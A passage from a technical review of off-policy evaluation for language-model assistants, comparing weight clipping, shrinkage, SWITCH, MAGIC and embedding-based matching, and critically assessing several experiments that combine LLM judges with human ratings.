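For each session, the minimum is at $\hat w=\lambda$, or at $w$ if that is smaller.

Their optimistic version bounds the bias using the predictor's average squared error, so a good predictor permits larger cuts. Its solution is

$$\hat w=\frac{\lambda w}{w^2+\lambda}.$$

This formula shrinks extreme weights toward zero, whereas clipping sets them to the largest weight it allows. With $\lambda=100$, a weight of 10 becomes 5, but a weight of 1,000 becomes 0.1. The estimate therefore relies almost entirely on the judge for the sessions with the most extreme weights. In the list of five, $\lambda=9$ halves the weight of 3.0, barely changes the weights below 1, and gives an estimate of 0.68.

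Su and colleagues compared clipping with optimistic shrinkage in 108 test conditions built from nine classification datasets, choosing the best $\lambda$ in hindsight. With a predictor fitted by ordinary regression, clipping was significantly better in 58 conditions and shrinkage in 28. With a predictor that was always zero, shrinkage was better in 51 and clipping in 21. One would expect the opposite pattern, with shrinkage doing best when the predictor is good. Su and colleagues recommend considering both methods.

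### Choosing the limit

In practice the company can't choose $\lambda$ in hindsight. The rule that Su and colleagues propose tries a range of values and picks the one that minimises

$$\widehat{\text{bias}}(\lambda)^2+\widehat{\mathrm{Var}}(\lambda).$$

They estimate the bias as the smallest of three quantities: the sample average of $(\hat w-w)(Y-g)$, and sample versions of the pessimistic and optimistic bounds. They prove that a rule of this kind does at least as well as the best unbiased candidate, apart from a term that shrinks like $n^{-3/2}$, provided that the bias estimates are upper bounds on the true bias.

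Adding two standard errors to each bias estimate is one way to meet that condition. This worked best when outcomes had no noise but was considerably less accurate when outcomes were random. Su and colleagues therefore recommend leaving out the margin, although this departs from the theory. Customer ratings are noisy, so the same advice probably applies to the support company.

The sample average of $(\hat w-w)(Y-g)$ can miss the bias from clipping because it depends on the same few heavy sessions as the correction. In the earlier example where one session in 1,000 has a weight of 1,000, a log of 200 sessions usually contains none of them. Clipping then changes nothing, so the estimated bias is zero at every limit. The share left to the judge is a safer guide because it uses the weights' known average of 1. The average weight in such a log is zero, so the share is 1, which means the evaluation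 depends entirely on the judge.

In a ranking experiment, the policies picked an ordered list of five documents from twenty. Shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by a factor of at least 1.5. Choosing $\lambda$ in hindsight reduced it much further, so Su and colleagues called for better rules for selecting $\lambda$.

Limiting the weights also changes how one should fit the predictor. In the classification experiments, fitting with squared importance weights was most often the best choice when the estimator limited the weights, but it had no such advantage without limits. The company could also fit its calibration map with squared weights, although a few sessions with large weights might then determine most of the map.

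### Switching to the judge

A blunter remedy is to drop the correction altogether wherever the weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$, so that $\hat w=w$ up to $\tau$ and $\hat w=0$ above it. Wang, Agarwal and Dudík (2016), in *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits*, introduced this estimator as SWITCH. *Off-Policy Evaluation Using Information Borrowing and Context-Based Switching* (2021) describes the version that starts from plain weighting. In the notation used here, it is

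$$\hat V=\frac1n\sum_{i:\,w(s_i)\le\tau}w(s_i)\,Y_i+\frac1m\sum_{j:\,w(\tilde s_j)>\tau}g(\tilde s_j).$$

This estimator needs weights for the generated sessions as well as the logged ones, so the company would have to score the new version's replies under the old version. The doubly robust estimator needs weights only for the logged sessions.

In the list of five, a threshold of 2 removes the session with the largest weight from the correction and leaves 60% of the evaluation to the judge. The estimate is then 0.77, compared with 0.65 when clipping at 2. Raising the threshold from just below 3 to just above it would change the estimate by 0.18, so the company should report how the result varies with $\tau$. SWITCH chooses $\tau$ with the same kind of rule as above, using the pessimistic bound for the bias.

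The case for switching rests on a limit that Wang, Agarwal and Dudík prove first. Suppose the mean reward lies between 0 and $R$, the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, and exact contexts practically never repeat. Then for a large enough sample, every estimator has a worst-case squared error of at least

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2\sigma^2]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[w^2R^2]}{700\,n}.$$

Plain weighting and the doubly robust estimate already achieve this rate, apart from the constant. Customers rarely write the same message twice, so the support company is in this regime. Without some trust in the judge, it can't expect any remedy to improve on the rate in every case. But the constant of 700 is large enough that methods with the same rate can still differ a lot in practice, and SWITCH can have much lower variance while matching the worst-case rate.

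*Minimax Off-Policy Evaluation for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) studies the simpler problem of repeated choices without context, where a suitably chosen switch is optimal up to a constant factor. Once the sample is large enough, the optimal switch no longer uses the model and becomes plain weighting, which is consistent with the advice to raise the limit as ratings accumulate.

### Blending several estimates

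Thomas and Brunskill combine estimates that rely on the model to different degrees. Their method, MAGIC, suits conversations because it can stop the weighting partway through a session. In the turn-by-turn notation, stopping after $j$ replies gives

$$D^{(j)}=v(h_1)+\sum_{t=1}^{j}w_{1:t}\bigl(v(h_{t+1})-q(h_t,a_t)\bigr).$$

The prediction $v(h_{j+1})$ replaces the rest of the session. With $j=0$, the estimate is the model's prediction alone. The complete estimate also includes the final residual. If each reply multiplies the average squared weight by 1.5, stopping after three replies keeps that average at 3.4, whereas it would reach 130 after twelve. MAGIC also normalises the weights, as self-normalised IPS does.

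MAGIC then averages these estimates, in proportions that minimise the estimated squared error of the result. This requires an estimate of each candidate's bias. Thomas and Brunskill use the candidate's distance from a 10% confidence interval around the fully weighted estimate, which extends only about an eighth of a standard error on each side. They use an interval because the distance from the fully weighted estimate itself would count that estimate's noise as bias.

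The list of five shows the calculation with just two candidates. The fully weighted estimate is 0.59 with a standard error of 0.18, so its 10% interval runs from 0.57 to 0.61. The judge-only estimate of 0.80 lies 0.19 above the interval, and this distance is its estimated bias. If its variance is negligible, its best proportion is

$$x=\frac{0.18^2}{0.18^2+0.19^2}\approx 0.47,$$

and the blend is 0.69. If the company knew the judge's bias exactly, blending would help most at the crossover from the previous section, where the two estimates have equal squared errors. An even mixture would then halve the error.

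MAGIC converges to the true value as the data grow, provided the fully weighted estimate is among the candidates and satisfies the usual conditions. Including that estimate is especially important when the rating comes only at the end, because every estimate that stops earlier uses real customers' messages but no human ratings, so it can correct the simulator's errors but not the judge's. In the order-number example, stopping just before the rating removes the simulator's error of 0.08 but keeps the judge's error of 0.08, giving an estimate of 0.70.

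### Weighting a summary of the session

Much of the variation in the weights comes from wording that may not affect any rating. Instead of cutting large weights, the company can average them over sessions that are alike in the ways that matter. Let $x(s)$ be some summary of a session. The weight of the summary is

$$\bar w(x)=\frac{P_\pi(x)}{P_{\pi_0}(x)}=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\bigl[w(s)\mid x(s)=x\bigr].$$

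Averaging can't increase the variance of the weights. The correction remains unbiased if all sessions with the same summary have the same mean residual. The company is therefore assuming that the judge's average error depends only on the summary.

In the earlier example with five choices, where the old version picked an option with probability 0.2 and the new one with 0.8, the session's squared weight averaged 363. If only the last choice affects the residual, the company can use that choice as the summary, which lowers the average to 3.25.

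Density-correction methods apply this idea to systems that act in steps. They estimate how much more often the new policy reaches a given state than the old policy does, and use this ratio in place of the product of all earlier ratios. *Towards Automatic Evaluation of Dialog Systems* (2021) applied them to dialogue. Whether they help depends on the definition of a state. If the state is the whole transcript, each state has only one history, and the density ratio equals the product of earlier ratios. The state therefore has to merge many transcripts while retaining whatever affects the rating.

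### Stabilising the weights with the judge score

Landesberg and Narayan use the judge score as the summary. Their procedure for single replies has five steps:

1. Rescale the raw weights to average 1.
2. On part of the data, fit one isotonic regression in which the weight never falls as the judge score rises, and another in which it never rises.
3. Use both to predict weights for the remaining data, and add a third candidate that gives every reply a weight of 1.
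4. Mix the three candidates in the proportions that minimise the variance of the weighted terms.
5. If the variance of the mixed weights exceeds 1, pull them towards 1 until it doesn't.

The five weights in the list, ordered by judge score, are 0.1, 3.0, 0.3, 1.0 and 0.6. The rising regression replaces each of the last four with their average, 1.225. This increases the effective sample size from 2.4 to 4.2, although the company has collected no new data and the old version is no more likely to write what the new version writes.

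Step 5 alone guarantees a high value. For weights that average 1, the effective sample size is the number of replies divided by one plus the variance, so a variance of at most 1 forces it to be at least half the sample. Landesberg and Narayan's results show how far this figure can depart from actual overlap:

| New policy | Effective sample size, raw | Effective sample size, stabilised | Logged replies in the new policy's typical set |
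| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the old one | 26.2% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| Different system prompt | 0.6% | 95.4% | 49.4% |
| Larger model | 0.7% | 82.1% | 19.0% |
| Deliberately unhelpful | 0.4% | 84.6% | 25.6% |

The figure calculated after stabilising the weights mainly reflects how evenly the procedure has spread them. Even perfect weights based on judge scores would only measure whether the two policies receive similar scores, and two assistants could have identical score distributions without ever producing the same text.

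These weights also do little to correct the doubly robust estimate. Under the old version, a calibrated judge's residuals average zero at each score. Weights that depend only on the score multiply each of these averages by a constant, so the expected correction is zero. In the earlier example where the judge gave every session the same score, every stabilised weight would be 1, so the estimate would stay at 0.54, as it did with prediction-powered inference. The true value is 0.66.

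This argument follows from the formulas. It may also help explain why Landesberg and Narayan saw no advantage for doubly robust estimation over the calibrated judge, a result they attribute to poor overlap. The summary can correct a calibrated judge only if it contains something that the calibration map did not use.

### Matching sessions by meaning

OTROPE, the method of Xiang and colleagues, uses a much richer summary, an embedding. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, with similar texts close together. The method needs no reply probabilities, so it also works with models behind closed interfaces. For single replies, it proceeds as follows:

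1. Have the judge score the $n$ rated replies from the old model and the $N$ unrated replies from the new one.
2. Embed every reply together with its prompt, and optionally compress the embeddings.
3. Compute the distance $c_{ij}$ between each rated reply $i$ and each new reply $j$.
4. Find the cheapest way to match the rated replies to the new ones.
5. Add the weighted human residuals to the judge's average score for the new replies.

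Step 4 is an optimal-transport problem, which asks how to move one pile of material into the shape of another at the lowest total cost. Let $\Gamma_{ij}$ be the amount moved from rated reply $i$ to new reply $j$. OTROPE solves

$$\min_{\hat w,\,\Gamma\ge 0}\ \sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\,c_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i\Gamma_{ij}=\frac1N,\qquad \sum_j\Gamma_{ij}=\hat w_i,$$

and the estimate is

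$$\hat V_{\text{OTROPE}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}g(\tilde s_j)+\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_i\bigl(Y_i-g(s_i)\bigr).$$

The weights $\hat w_i$ can take any non-negative values that sum to one, so the exact solution matches each new reply entirely to its nearest rated reply. A rated reply's weight is then the share of new replies matched to it. In practice, Xiang and colleagues add a smoothing term that spreads each match over several rated replies, and they adjust the weights by gradient descent.

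In the first clarifying example, suppose clarifying questions and immediate answers form two clusters. The new version clarifies in 80% of sessions, so the rated clarifying sessions share a total weight of 0.8. The correction is 0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.18, the same as with importance weights. Clarifying questions with different wording fall in the same cluster, so token probabilities don't matter. The weights sum to one, so the correction can't vanish just because every weight is tiny, as it can in the collapse Proposition 2 describes.

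### What the guarantee requires

The first assumption is overlap in the embedding space, which means the old model must have some chance of producing a reply near any that the new model might give. This is easier to satisfy than overlap in exact wording, but if the new version offers phone calls, those replies may still fall in a region with no rated examples.

To check this assumption, Xiang and colleagues compared each new reply's distance to the nearest rated reply with its distance to the nearest other new reply. The ratio of the first distance to the second was 0.98 on data from Chatbot Arena. It was between 5.7 and 5.9 on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of replies with preference labels, which they interpreted as weak overlap. But the distances to rated replies were similar on both datasets, at about 0.86 and 0.95, and the ratios differ mainly because the new replies in RewardBench 2 are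 very close to one another. A ratio near 1 means that rated replies are about as close as other new replies, but both could be far away.

The method also assumes that the mean residual depends only on the embedding and changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The error of the correction is then at most $L$ times the transport distance to the new model's true distribution. "Your refund has been approved" and "Your refund has not been approved" may have similar embeddings but very different ratings. This is not a problem if the judge's scores reflect the difference, because only the residuals have to be similar.

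To obtain a rate, Xiang and colleagues assume in addition that the old model's replies aren't too sparse around any new reply. The chance of landing within a small distance $\eta$ must be at least proportional to $\eta^{d_0}$, where $d_0$ is roughly the number of directions in which the embeddings really vary. The error is then of order

$$N^{-1/2}+n^{-1/d_0}+N^{-1/d},$$

where $d$ is the dimension of the embedding. The last term looks avoidable. One can compare the weighted residuals directly with the average residual of the $N$ new replies, and that average converges at the usual rate of $N^{-1/2}$.

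The middle term remains, and it shrinks slowly as the number of ratings grows. Xiang and colleagues estimate $d_0$ at about 24 for Arena and 29 for RewardBench 2. With $d_0=24$, going from 2,000 to 10,000 ratings reduces the term by 6%, and halving it would take nearly 17 million times as many ratings. The theorem gives an upper bound, so actual errors may shrink faster, but it gives the company little reason to expect that.

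The proofs also assume that a human rating is a fixed function of the text. In practice, customers rate the same text differently, and if this noise has variance $\sigma^2$, it adds $\sigma^2\sum_i\hat w_i^2$ to the variance of the estimate. When many new replies share a few nearest neighbours, the estimate depends on the noise in a few customers' ratings, just as it does with large importance weights.

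Another theorem establishes the double robustness. If the judge's largest error over all texts shrinks to zero, the estimate converges for any non-negative weights that sum to one. This is a demanding condition on the judge, and the result does not depend on optimal transport, since it also holds for equal weights.

### From single replies to whole sessions

Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work. The most direct extension would embed whole sessions and match rated sessions to generated ones. A single embedding would have to preserve every detail that affects the residual, such as whether the assistant granted a refund in its eighth reply. Longer texts can also differ in more ways, which would probably raise $d_0$.

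The user simulator causes a separate problem, because matching to generated sessions moves the weights towards simulated customers' behaviour. Even with perfect matching, the method would estimate the average rating real people would give to sessions with simulated customers. In the order-number example, 90% of simulated customers supply the number, so the estimate would be 0.9 × 0.74 + 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.70, although the true value is 0.62.

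A turn-by-turn version of the method could keep the real customers' messages and match only the assistant's replies. It would need to compare the two assistant versions' replies to the same transcript, but the log contains only one reply to each transcript. The method would therefore have to borrow replies from similar transcripts, and also assume that customers in similar conversations respond in similar ways.

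## What experiments with language models have found

Three studies have tried doubly robust estimation on language-model output. Landesberg and Narayan used single replies, with GPT-5 in place of human raters. Xiang and colleagues used people's preferences between single replies. Ozolcer and Bae used star ratings from only seven people, who held multi-turn conversations with an assistant. None of these studies matches the support company's situation, and each design limits what can be concluded from its results.

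### Five policies, with GPT-5 as the rater

Landesberg and Narayan took 5,000 opening messages from English conversations on Chatbot Arena. They dropped 39 because log-probabilities were missing or failed their checks, which left 4,961. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B with a standard system prompt. Four other policies answered the same messages: a copy of the logging policy with a different random seed, the same model with another system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a policy that gave deliberately confusing, unhelpful answers.

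GPT-5 scored all of the roughly 25,000 replies, and its average score for a policy served as that policy's true value. The judge was GPT-4.1 nano, which costs about a sixteenth as much. Each run used a sample of 500 to 5,000 messages, with GPT-5's scores available for 5% to 100% of them. Each of the 13 estimators was tested in 1,250 runs.

The main measure was how often an estimator ranked two policies correctly. The table also gives the typical error of the estimated values on a scale from 0 to 1, calculated without the unhelpful policy.

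| Estimator | Pairs in the right order | Typical error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judge-only, raw scores | 90.9% | 0.083 |
| Judge-only, calibrated | 91.8% | 0.022 |
| Judge-only, calibrated with reply length | 94.4% | 0.026 |
| Doubly robust, raw weights | 78.3% | 0.046 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights | 90.9% | 0.022 |
| Doubly robust, stabilised weights and reply length | 94.1% | 0.026 |
| Weighting alone, stabilised | 47.1% | 0.025 |
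| Weighting alone, self-normalised | 38.3% | 0.160 |

Self-normalised weighting got fewer than half of the pairs right, which is worse than guessing. It uses only replies from the logging policy, Llama with a standard prompt, which hardly ever writes a deliberately confusing answer, so nothing in the data forces the unhelpful policy's estimate down.

The unhelpful policy also inflates the high scores, because it appears in four of the ten pairs. An estimator that always ranked it last and guessed on the other six pairs would score 70% on average. If the best judge-only method always ranked it last, its 94.4% overall means it scored about 91% on the other six. One of those six pairs compares the logging policy with a copy of itself, so any difference between them is due to chance.

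A low value in the error column doesn't show that a method would detect a real improvement or decline. Stabilised weighting had an error of 0.025, almost as low as the calibrated judge's 0.022, even though it ranked policies no better than chance. Its weights were nearly equal, so it probably gave every policy roughly the logging policy's average. That estimate was close for each of the ordinary policies because their values were all near 0.75.

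Adding reply length to the calibration improved the ranking but raised the typical error from 0.022 to 0.026. A team that only wants to pick the better version would accept the larger error, but the support company wants to know the rating itself.

Calibration failed for the unhelpful policy, whose GPT-5 scores were on average 0.31 lower than the calibrated judge predicted. The paper argues that the ranking still holds because the policy's "corrected value" is about 0.48, well below the others' 0.75. This can't be right as written, because a corrected value of 0.48 implies an uncorrected estimate of 0.79, which would have ranked the unhelpful policy first. The argument works if 0.48 is the uncorrected estimate, in which case the true value is about 0.17.

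### Why the near-tie says little about human ratings

Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust estimate to win, and they blame poor overlap for the near-tie between 94.4% and 94.1%. A simpler explanation is that their correction term uses calibrated judge scores in place of ratings. Let $z_i$ be the judge score of logged reply $i$, combined with its length in some versions. The correction term in the experiment is

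$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\hat w_i\bigl[f(z_i)-f_{-k}(z_i)\bigr],$$

where $f$ is the calibrator fitted on all of GPT-5's scores and $f_{-k}$ is the calibrator fitted without the part of the data that contains reply $i$. The researchers say that they fit no separate model of the reply's text. Both terms in the brackets are therefore estimates of the same curve, and GPT-5's score for the reply itself appears in neither of them. It has an influence only because it helped to fit $f$.

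The remaining differences are small. For example, suppose 500 rated replies have the same judge score, and GPT-5's average scores in the five parts used for cross-fitting are 0.60, 0.65, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The full calibrator gives all 500 replies 0.70. The calibrator fitted without the first part gives 0.725, so the difference for replies in that part is 0.70 − 0.725 = −0.025. For the other four parts, the differences are −0.0125, 0, 0.0125 and 0.025.

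These differences add up to zero. Stabilised weights depend almost entirely on the judge score, so the 500 replies have nearly equal weights and the correction is close to zero. The experiment therefore compared the judge-only estimate with the same estimate plus a near-zero correction, so a tie is expected.

Raw weights can vary a lot between replies with the same judge score. If one reply in the last part had nearly all the weight, the correction would be 0.025, enough to reorder policies a few hundredths apart. This may be why the raw-weight version ordered only 78.3% of pairs correctly. If the correction had used GPT-5's actual scores, the average residual in that part would have been 0.80 − 0.675 = 0.125, five times as large.

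Estimates corrected with real residuals would not necessarily have been more accurate than the calibrated judge's. With raw weights, the effective sample size was about 30 replies for the policy with a different prompt and 35 for the larger model, out of 4,961. If the residuals had a standard deviation of 0.15, the correction's standard error would be about 0.03 even with a GPT-5 score for every reply, and about 0.05 with scores for a quarter of them. Both are larger than the calibrated judge's typical error of 0.022.

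The unhelpful policy is different because the judge's error was so large, at 0.31. According to the variance formula, the policy's effective sample size of about 20 would be enough to remove most of that error. But the heavily weighted replies all came from a model meant to be helpful. They were probably ordinary answers that the judge scored correctly, in which case their residuals would not have revealed the error.

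The effective sample size of 26% for the identical copy showed that the weights were unreliable too. Landesberg and Narayan say they can't cleanly separate the harm done by wrong probabilities from that done by poor overlap. The experiment is good evidence that token-level weights failed in this setup and that a calibrated judge ranked most of these policies well. It provides almost no evidence about a correction built from human ratings.

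### A calibrated judge when more outcomes are good

A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to the company's problem. It used 9,999 pairs of Arena replies with a recorded preference, and GPT-4o mini predicted which reply had won. The first reply won about 51% of the time in the test data. Landesberg and Narayan then varied this share in the calibration data. Their estimate for the test data was 14 percentage points too low when the first reply won 30% of the calibration pairs, and 14 points too high when it won 70%.

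An imperfect judge's score leaves the outcome for each pair uncertain, so calibration shifts the score towards the outcomes that were common in the calibration data. For example, if a new support assistant satisfies more customers than the old version, but the judge was calibrated on the old version's data, the new assistant's calibrated scores would be pulled towards the old version's average.

An older method kept the bias below 0.007 in every condition. It measures how often the judge correctly labels wins and how often it correctly labels losses, then uses those rates to correct the share of wins it predicts. But it was much noisier when the two datasets matched, with a typical error of 0.032 compared with 0.009. It also assumes that the two rates stay the same under the new policy, though a change in writing style could alter them. Importance-weighted residuals are meant to handle both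 problems, but the experiment didn't include them.

### Human preferences between single replies

Xiang and colleagues replaced GPT-5's scores with preference labels. They paired each reply from a policy with another model's reply to the same prompt and recorded whether the label favoured the policy's reply. A policy's value is the share of these comparisons it wins. They hid the labels for the target policy's replies from the estimators so they could check each estimate against the actual win rate.

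On RewardBench 2, the logged replies came from three open models, and the two targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a mix of its replies with replies written by people. On Chatbot Arena, the logging policy was Koala 13B, an early open model, and the targets were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Five judges, each with fewer than 15 billion parameters, predicted the labels. One version used a trained model to combine their votes, and the other used a simple majority.

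The table gives the average absolute error over ten repetitions. Where there are two numbers, the first is for the trained combination and the second for the majority vote.

| Target policy | True win rate | DeepSeek-V3.1 as sole judge | Unweighted correction | Doubly robust | OTROPE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people | 0.870 | 0.164 | 0.105 / 0.097 | 0.129 / 0.123 | 0.071 / 0.066 |
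| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.843 | 0.159 | 0.139 / 0.122 | 0.125 / 0.125 | 0.103 / 0.088 |
| GPT-4 | 0.755 | 0.153 | 0.086 / 0.124 | 0.088 / 0.130 | 0.049 / 0.029 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.607 | 0.228 | 0.075 / 0.108 | 0.065 / 0.093 | 0.010 / 0.013 |

For the mixed target, the small judges alone had errors of 0.25 to 0.30. The doubly robust correction roughly halved this error, and OTROPE, which matches replies by meaning, reduced it to about 0.07. In all eight comparisons, small judges with a correction had lower error than DeepSeek-V3.1, a far larger model, without one, even when the correction was unweighted (prediction-powered inference). Adding some human labels thus reduced error more than using a stronger judge, which is probably the most useful result in the table for a team with a limited budget.

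The weights contributed much less. The doubly robust estimate was more accurate than the unweighted correction in only three of the eight comparisons.

### Weights from a classifier

Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the target policy's replies from the logged ones, and converted its predictions into these weights. They didn't use ratios of token probabilities because the experiment treated the models as closed. When the two samples are equally large, the weight equals the classifier's odds, so a logged reply given a probability of 0.8 of coming from the target policy would have a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4.

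The results for plain weighting suggest that the classifier's weights were poor. Plain weighting had errors of 0.414 for GPT-4 and 0.272 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. If both estimates were too low, they were 0.341 and 0.335, nearly equal although the models' true win rates differ by 0.15. Both estimates used the same Koala replies, and the weights apparently did little to distinguish the two targets.

A robustness check supports this explanation. The researchers gave the classifier simple word statistics instead of neural text embeddings. With the majority vote, the judge's predictions did not change, and the errors of the unweighted correction stayed at 0.124 for GPT-4 and 0.108 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. But the doubly robust error fell from 0.130 to 0.105 for GPT-4 and from 0.093 to 0.036 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Because the judge and the human labels were the same, only the weights could have caused the drop.

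In this check, ordinary doubly robust estimation also matched or beat OTROPE in two of four cases. It had a lower error for GPT-4 with the majority vote (0.105 compared with 0.114), and the two methods tied at 0.006 for GPT-3.5 Turbo with the trained combination. OTROPE's advantage therefore depends partly on how well the weights used in ordinary doubly robust estimation are estimated.

### Bias or noise

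The doubly robust errors hardly varied between repetitions. For the mixed target, their standard deviation was 0.006 to 0.008, compared with an average error of about 0.125. This stability suggests a bias that more data wouldn't remove, though it comes partly from the overlap between samples. Each repetition drew 1,600 ratings from a pool of only 1,723, so any two shared more than 90% of their data. For the other three targets, the overlap was about 99%.

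A smaller test with GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a fairer picture because each repetition used only 800 of the 1,615 available ratings, so the repetitions overlapped less. The standard deviation of the doubly robust error rose from 0.002–0.004 to about 0.015. Adjusting for the remaining overlap gives roughly 0.02 for independent samples of that size. The average errors were 0.077 and 0.091, about four times as large, so bias is still the better explanation, though the evidence for it is weaker than the original standard deviations suggest.

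OTROPE's errors for Claude 3.5 Sonnet varied widely between repetitions, with standard deviations of 0.077 and 0.083, even though the repetitions shared almost all of their ratings. Xiang and colleagues attribute this variation to the mixture of models in the data. Leaving out a handful of ratings should not change an estimate this much unless a few replies have a large share of the weight. OTROPE's advantage of 0.02 to 0.04 over the doubly robust estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet could easily be chance. Its advantage on Chatbot Arena is more convincing because its errors there were smaller and varied less.

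### What exact weights can do

The same paper's simulation, in which the doubly robust estimate collapsed under large shifts, used exact weights. Its milder settings therefore show how the estimator performs without errors in the weights. At the mildest shift between policies, the true value is about 4. With 1,000 labelled samples, the average errors were:

| Estimator | Average error |
| --- | --- |
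| Unweighted correction, poor predictor | 2.06 |
| Doubly robust, poor predictor | 1.14 |
| Weighting alone | 0.92 |
| Doubly robust, predictor fitted to the labels | 0.55 |
| OTROPE, poor predictor | 0.20 |

The judge can make the estimate much better or much worse even when the weights are perfect. A poor predictor got the direction of an important effect wrong, and subtracting its predictions made the estimate worse than weighting alone. A simple linear model, fitted using the prompt but not the reply, reduced the error by 40%.

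At the next level of shift, the doubly robust estimator's error with the fitted predictor was 4.12, about the same as the unweighted correction's 4.00. The weights were still exact, but a few had become very large.

OTROPE did best throughout, but the setup helped it. Xiang and colleagues gave it an embedding that consisted of exactly the two quantities that determined the average outcome. A real embedding of a support conversation has hundreds of dimensions, and nobody knows in advance which of them affect the rating.

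### A health coach with seven users

Ozolcer and Bae's data are the closest to the company's, since the ratings came from the people who had the conversations. Seven students uploaded health records from their phones, talked to a coach over several days, and rated 280 of its replies from one to five stars. The outcome model predicted these ratings from features of the turn and the user, and the paper doesn't describe it as a language-model judge.

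The study compared four rules for when the coach should use tools such as web search or data analysis: never, always, according to simple triggers, or according to triggers adjusted for the user's health literacy. Estimates of the coach's own probabilities of using a tool were off by about 16 percentage points on average. Because each weight is inversely proportional to the estimated probability, an estimate of 0.36 when the true probability is 0.20 makes the weight little more than half its correct size. Clipping the weights at 50 affected at most about one turn, so extreme weights were not the main concern.

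In the raw data, replies that used a tool averaged 4.02 stars and the others 4.38, a difference of 0.40 standard deviations. The doubly robust estimates for always and never using a tool differed by only 0.03. One plausible reason is that the coach used tools for harder requests, which would have received lower ratings anyway. The method is designed to separate the effect of tool use from that of request difficulty, but the pilot included no experiment that could confirm the result.

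There is also reason to doubt the satisfaction estimates. They were on a standardised scale, where zero would normally be the average rating in the log, yet the estimates for all four rules were between −0.62 and −0.66. Always using tools and never using them could both be much worse than what the coach did, if the coach was very good at choosing when to use them. Errors in the reconstructed probabilities could produce the same pattern.

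Ozolcer and Bae also combined satisfaction, tool success and engagement into a single score. Always using tools had the highest score, 0.304, with a 95% interval from 0.001 to 0.524. This overlaps considerably with the interval for never using them, which ran from −0.045 to 0.198.

The paper emphasizes differences between users more. For people with low health literacy and high confidence in their own abilities, always using tools lowered estimated satisfaction by 1.44 standard deviations. But the study divides seven people into four groups, so at least one group has no more than one member. An estimate based on one student could reflect that student's taste rather than the effect of low literacy.

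Average ratings fell from 4.36 stars in the first five turns to 4.12 after the fifteenth. The estimates measure value per turn rather than over a whole session, so they would not include the benefit of a rule that slowed this decline.

### The comparison that is still missing

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have tested the full method on multi-turn logs with human ratings and a live comparison. Such a test would use sessions with the old version to predict the new version's average rating, then compare that prediction with ratings from real users of the new version.

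A company could run this test on a past release if it had randomly assigned customers to the two versions. It would hide the new version's ratings, compute the estimate from the old version's logs, and compare that estimate with the live average. With 1,000 live ratings and a standard deviation of 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale, the live average has a standard error of about 0.01, which is small enough to detect errors as large as most of those in the preference experiments.

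However, one release would give only one measurement of the error. Even correct 95% intervals would miss the true value in about one release in twenty, so checking the intervals would take many releases. A shared benchmark would need logs from several companies, including the exact text that each old version received and the probabilities of its replies.

| Study and setting | Outcome source | Weights | Comparison | Finding |
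| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landesberg and Narayan: single replies, five policies | GPT-5 scores | Token probabilities, raw or stabilised | GPT-5's average for each policy | Calibrated judge-only and doubly robust estimates nearly tied, but the residuals contained no direct ratings |
| Xiang and colleagues: simulation | Simulated outcomes | Exact | Known true value | Doubly robust estimation helped under a mild shift with a fitted predictor, and the gain disappeared under a larger one |
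| Xiang and colleagues: single replies, four targets | Preference labels | Classifier, or matching by meaning | Hidden labels for the target's replies | Human labels reduced the judge's error; classifier weights added little; OTROPE was usually the most accurate |
| Ozolcer and Bae: turns in a health-coaching pilot | Star ratings from seven users | Estimated probabilities of tool and style choices, clipped at 50 | No live test | The satisfaction estimates for the four rules were almost equal, and they covered single turns only |

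## Checking an estimate and deciding what to do with it

Until someone publishes a live test of the method, the company has to assess each estimate from its own data. It can run six checks before any customer sees the new version, and each can miss an error that another would catch.

### The average weight

Correct weights average 1 when overlap holds, so the first step is to average the raw weights. With 8,000 sessions and an average squared weight of 3.3, this average has a standard error of √(2.3/8,000) = 0.017, so an average of 0.90 would clearly indicate a problem. An average well above 1 suggests that the probabilities are wrong, as in the example of logs from several old versions. An average well below 1 can also mean that the log lacks the most heavily weighted sessions, or that the old version never gives some of the new version's replies.

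Errors in the weights can cancel in the overall average, so it helps to check the average within groups too. Both versions receive the same first messages, so the weights should average 1 in any group defined by the first message. Suppose refund requests are a third of the log. If the weights average 0.6 for refund requests and 1.2 for everything else, the overall average is exactly 1 even though the weights are wrong in both groups.

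Self-normalised and stabilised weights average 1 by construction, so the company has to run this check before any rescaling. The check also misses some serious mistakes. For example, a bug that attached each weight to the wrong session wouldn't change the average.

### Effective sample size and the largest weights

The second check is the effective sample size, which is low when a few sessions have most of the weight. *Lessons from Contextual Bandit Learning in a Customer Support Bot* (2019) recommends it for finding problems in a production system. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Lee et al., 2026) reports an extreme case from hospital records. For a policy that let a language model choose treatments, 500 patients had an effective sample size of 2.1, and one patient had 63% of the total weight.

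The precision of the correction depends on the effective sample size, not on its fraction of the full sample. An effective sample size of 2,000 from 200,000 sessions is far more useful than 50 from 100, although it is only 1% of the sample. It is therefore better to divide the residual variance by the effective sample size, take the square root, and check whether this standard error is small enough for the decision. Common thresholds instead use fractions of the sample. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026), a study of stroke treatment, cites 10% as a common minimum and reports 0.21%, or 94 out of 44,894 patients. Landesberg and Narayan use 30% by default.

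The figure uses only the weights, not the ratings. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) therefore accepts it as a check on whether the sampled data suit the comparison, but not as a measure of how accurate a particular estimate is.

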